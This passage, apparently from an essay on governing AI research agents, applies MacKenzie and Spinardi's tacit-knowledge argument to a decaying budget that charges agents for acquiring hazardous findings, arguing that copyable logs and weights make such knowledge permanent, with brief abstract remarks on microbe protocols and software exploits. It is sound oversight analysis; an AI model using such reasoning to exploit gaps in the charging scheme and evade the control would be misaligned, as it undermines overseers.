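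MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is most convincing in a modest form. A state that stopped designing weapons for decades would probably need time to recover the ability, and longer for sophisticated weapons than for crude ones. This delay improves safety, but it depends on people stopping the work.

### Agents that write everything down

A research agent on a monthly budget works without a break. It uses its earlier findings whenever they help, and each use gives it another chance to record them. MacKenzie suggests that tacit knowledge might vanish after a break of, say, two generations. The decaying account in the worked example halves a finding's weight about every 20 days, and nothing in the history of weapons laboratories supports forgetting that fast.

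Much of what an agent learns is also explicit from the start. It reads text, writes code and receives results as files. All of these can be copied without loss, and a new agent can open them immediately. MacKenzie himself says that explicit knowledge can't be lost once it's widely distributed and stored, barring social catastrophe.

AI models have something like tacit knowledge. Training on many examples gives a model skills that nobody has written down as rules and that the model and its developers may be unable to explain fully. But these skills are stored in the weights, which a developer can copy in full. A laboratory that loses a senior designer may need ten years to train another, whereas a company that shuts down an agent can restart the same model from a file. The skill disappears only if everyone who has the file deletes it.

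The argument about tacit knowledge is stronger for physical work. An agent may write a correct protocol for growing a microbe while a human technician does the work and learns which small details matter. The agent's log would then contain the instructions and the result, but perhaps not the technician's hands-on skill. Someone who stole the log could fail just as a scientist can when following a written method for the first time.

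This could justify a lower charge when the agent acquires the protocol, because the protocol is less useful for building a weapon without the technician's skill. It doesn't justify a later refill, because the agent never had that skill to forget and still has everything it was charged for. The gap may narrow over time if the technician describes the missing details, or if a robot takes over the work and records every movement.

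Computer security may have no such gap. A program that exploits a software flaw can contain all the steps, and it runs the same way for someone who doesn't understand it. Even if the agent forgot how it found the flaw, the danger would be unchanged as long as the flaw is unrepaired and a copy of the program exists.
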